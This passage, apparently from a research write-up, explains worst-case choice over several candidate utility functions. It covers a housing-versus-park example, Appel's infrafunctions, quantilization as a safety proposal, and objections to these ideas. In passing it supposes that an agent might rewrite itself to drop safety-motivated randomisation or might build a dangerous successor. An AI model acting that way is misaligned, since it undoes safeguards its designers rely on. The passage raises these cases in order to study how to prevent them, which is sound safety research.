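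A commenter replied that the utility function that leads to good behaviour depends on how the agent makes decisions, so the right one for a worst-case agent may look strange to people. That would make it harder to check what the agent has learned about people. Dearnaley thought that a successful learner's utility function should make sense to us, since it has to rank outcomes and gambles as we do. Neither settled whether the agent would choose to learn.

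An example shows that it can have good reason to. Suppose a system must decide what to build on an empty site. Utility function U₁ describes the preferences of people who mainly want housing, and U₂ describes those of people who mainly want a park.

| Policy | U₁ | U₂ | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build housing | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Build a park | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Build some of each | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
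| Housing with probability 3/8, otherwise a park | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ask people, then build what they want | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Asking raises the worst case from 0.5 to 0.8, so the agent asks whenever the loss from asking is less than 0.3. Murphy can still choose what people want, but the agent can respond to that choice after asking.

This requires a law that connects people's answers to their wishes. If the answers are right at least 90% of the time, following them guarantees 0.72, which is better than 0.5. If the law doesn't restrict how answers relate to wishes, Murphy can make everyone say the opposite of what they want. Following the answers then guarantees nothing, so the agent is right not to give up utility to get them. The agent also won't ask if one of its candidate utility functions gives every outcome 0, because the worst case is then 0 whatever it learns. Weighting the candidates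 would avoid this.

### Choosing by the worst utility function

Appel developed a general theory of such choices in *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* (Appel, 2023). Let μ be a probability distribution over the agent's options. An infrafunction F gives μ its lowest expected utility over a set of utility functions:

F(μ) = min over U in the set of E_μ[U].

Taking the worst case over a set of utility functions mirrors the lower expectation, which takes it over a set of distributions. The set of utility functions must be closed and convex, and must include every continuous function that is nowhere lower than some member. Adding the functions needed to meet these conditions never changes the minimum. Appel proves that every concave way of scoring distributions, subject to a mild continuity condition, is the worst case over exactly one such set.

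An agent that maximises an infrafunction may strictly prefer to randomise. In the table, the lottery between housing and a park has a better worst case than any fixed plan. Some proposals for safer AI rely on random choices. The usual objection to them is that an agent with a single utility function never gains by randomising, so a capable one would rewrite itself to stop. Appel shows that an agent with an infrafunction has no incentive to rewrite itself this way if it updates the infrafunction correctly.

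The update works much like the one for infradistributions. It gives each utility function an offset that reflects how well the agent scores on that function in the branches that didn't happen. Suppose a fair coin determines whether the agent gets to choose what to build. If it lands heads, the outcome is worth 0 under U₁ and 1 under U₂. If it lands tails, the agent builds housing for certain, because the heads branch already contributes 0.5 to the expected value of U₂. Each function then has an expected value of 0.5 over the whole plan.

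One proposal Appel covers is quantilization. A quantilizer starts from a reference distribution, such as what a person might do, and picks at random among, say, the top 1% of actions instead of taking the highest-scoring one. This is the best worst-case choice for an agent that knows only that its utility function differs from the true one by at most ε on average over the reference distribution. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely actions and ε is 0.001. The whole error could fall on the highest-scoring action, making its true utility 1 lower than its score. If the agent picks at random among the top 100, the error can lower its expected utility by at most 0.01.

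How cautious the agent is depends on how the designer measures the error. If the limit applies to the largest error on any reference action instead of the average error, the agent takes the best-looking action with nonzero probability under the reference distribution. Infrafunctions also include rules that don't look like worst cases, such as the geometric mean of several non-negative utility functions, familiar from John Nash's theory of bargaining. Appel doesn't know which set of functions this mean is the worst case over.

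A commenter objected that Appel had assumed away most of the difficulty by putting a limit on the error. If the limit holds, an ordinary quantilizer wouldn't build a dangerous successor either, because actions that do so must be very rare in the reference distribution. It is hard to find a reference distribution for which anyone can justify the limit. One can't measure how good a supposedly safe agent's behaviour is by running it many times, because those runs would include its most dangerous actions.

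If the true utility function isn't in the set, the worst case over the set guarantees nothing about it. Suppose people want some of each on the site, and value that plan at 1 and the other two at 0. The lottery guarantees 0.5 under both U₁ and U₂, but it always gives these people 0. The agent may never discover the mistake, because it judges what it has built by the same two utility functions that led it to choose the lottery. When a law is false, by contrast, rewards below the guarantee can reveal it.
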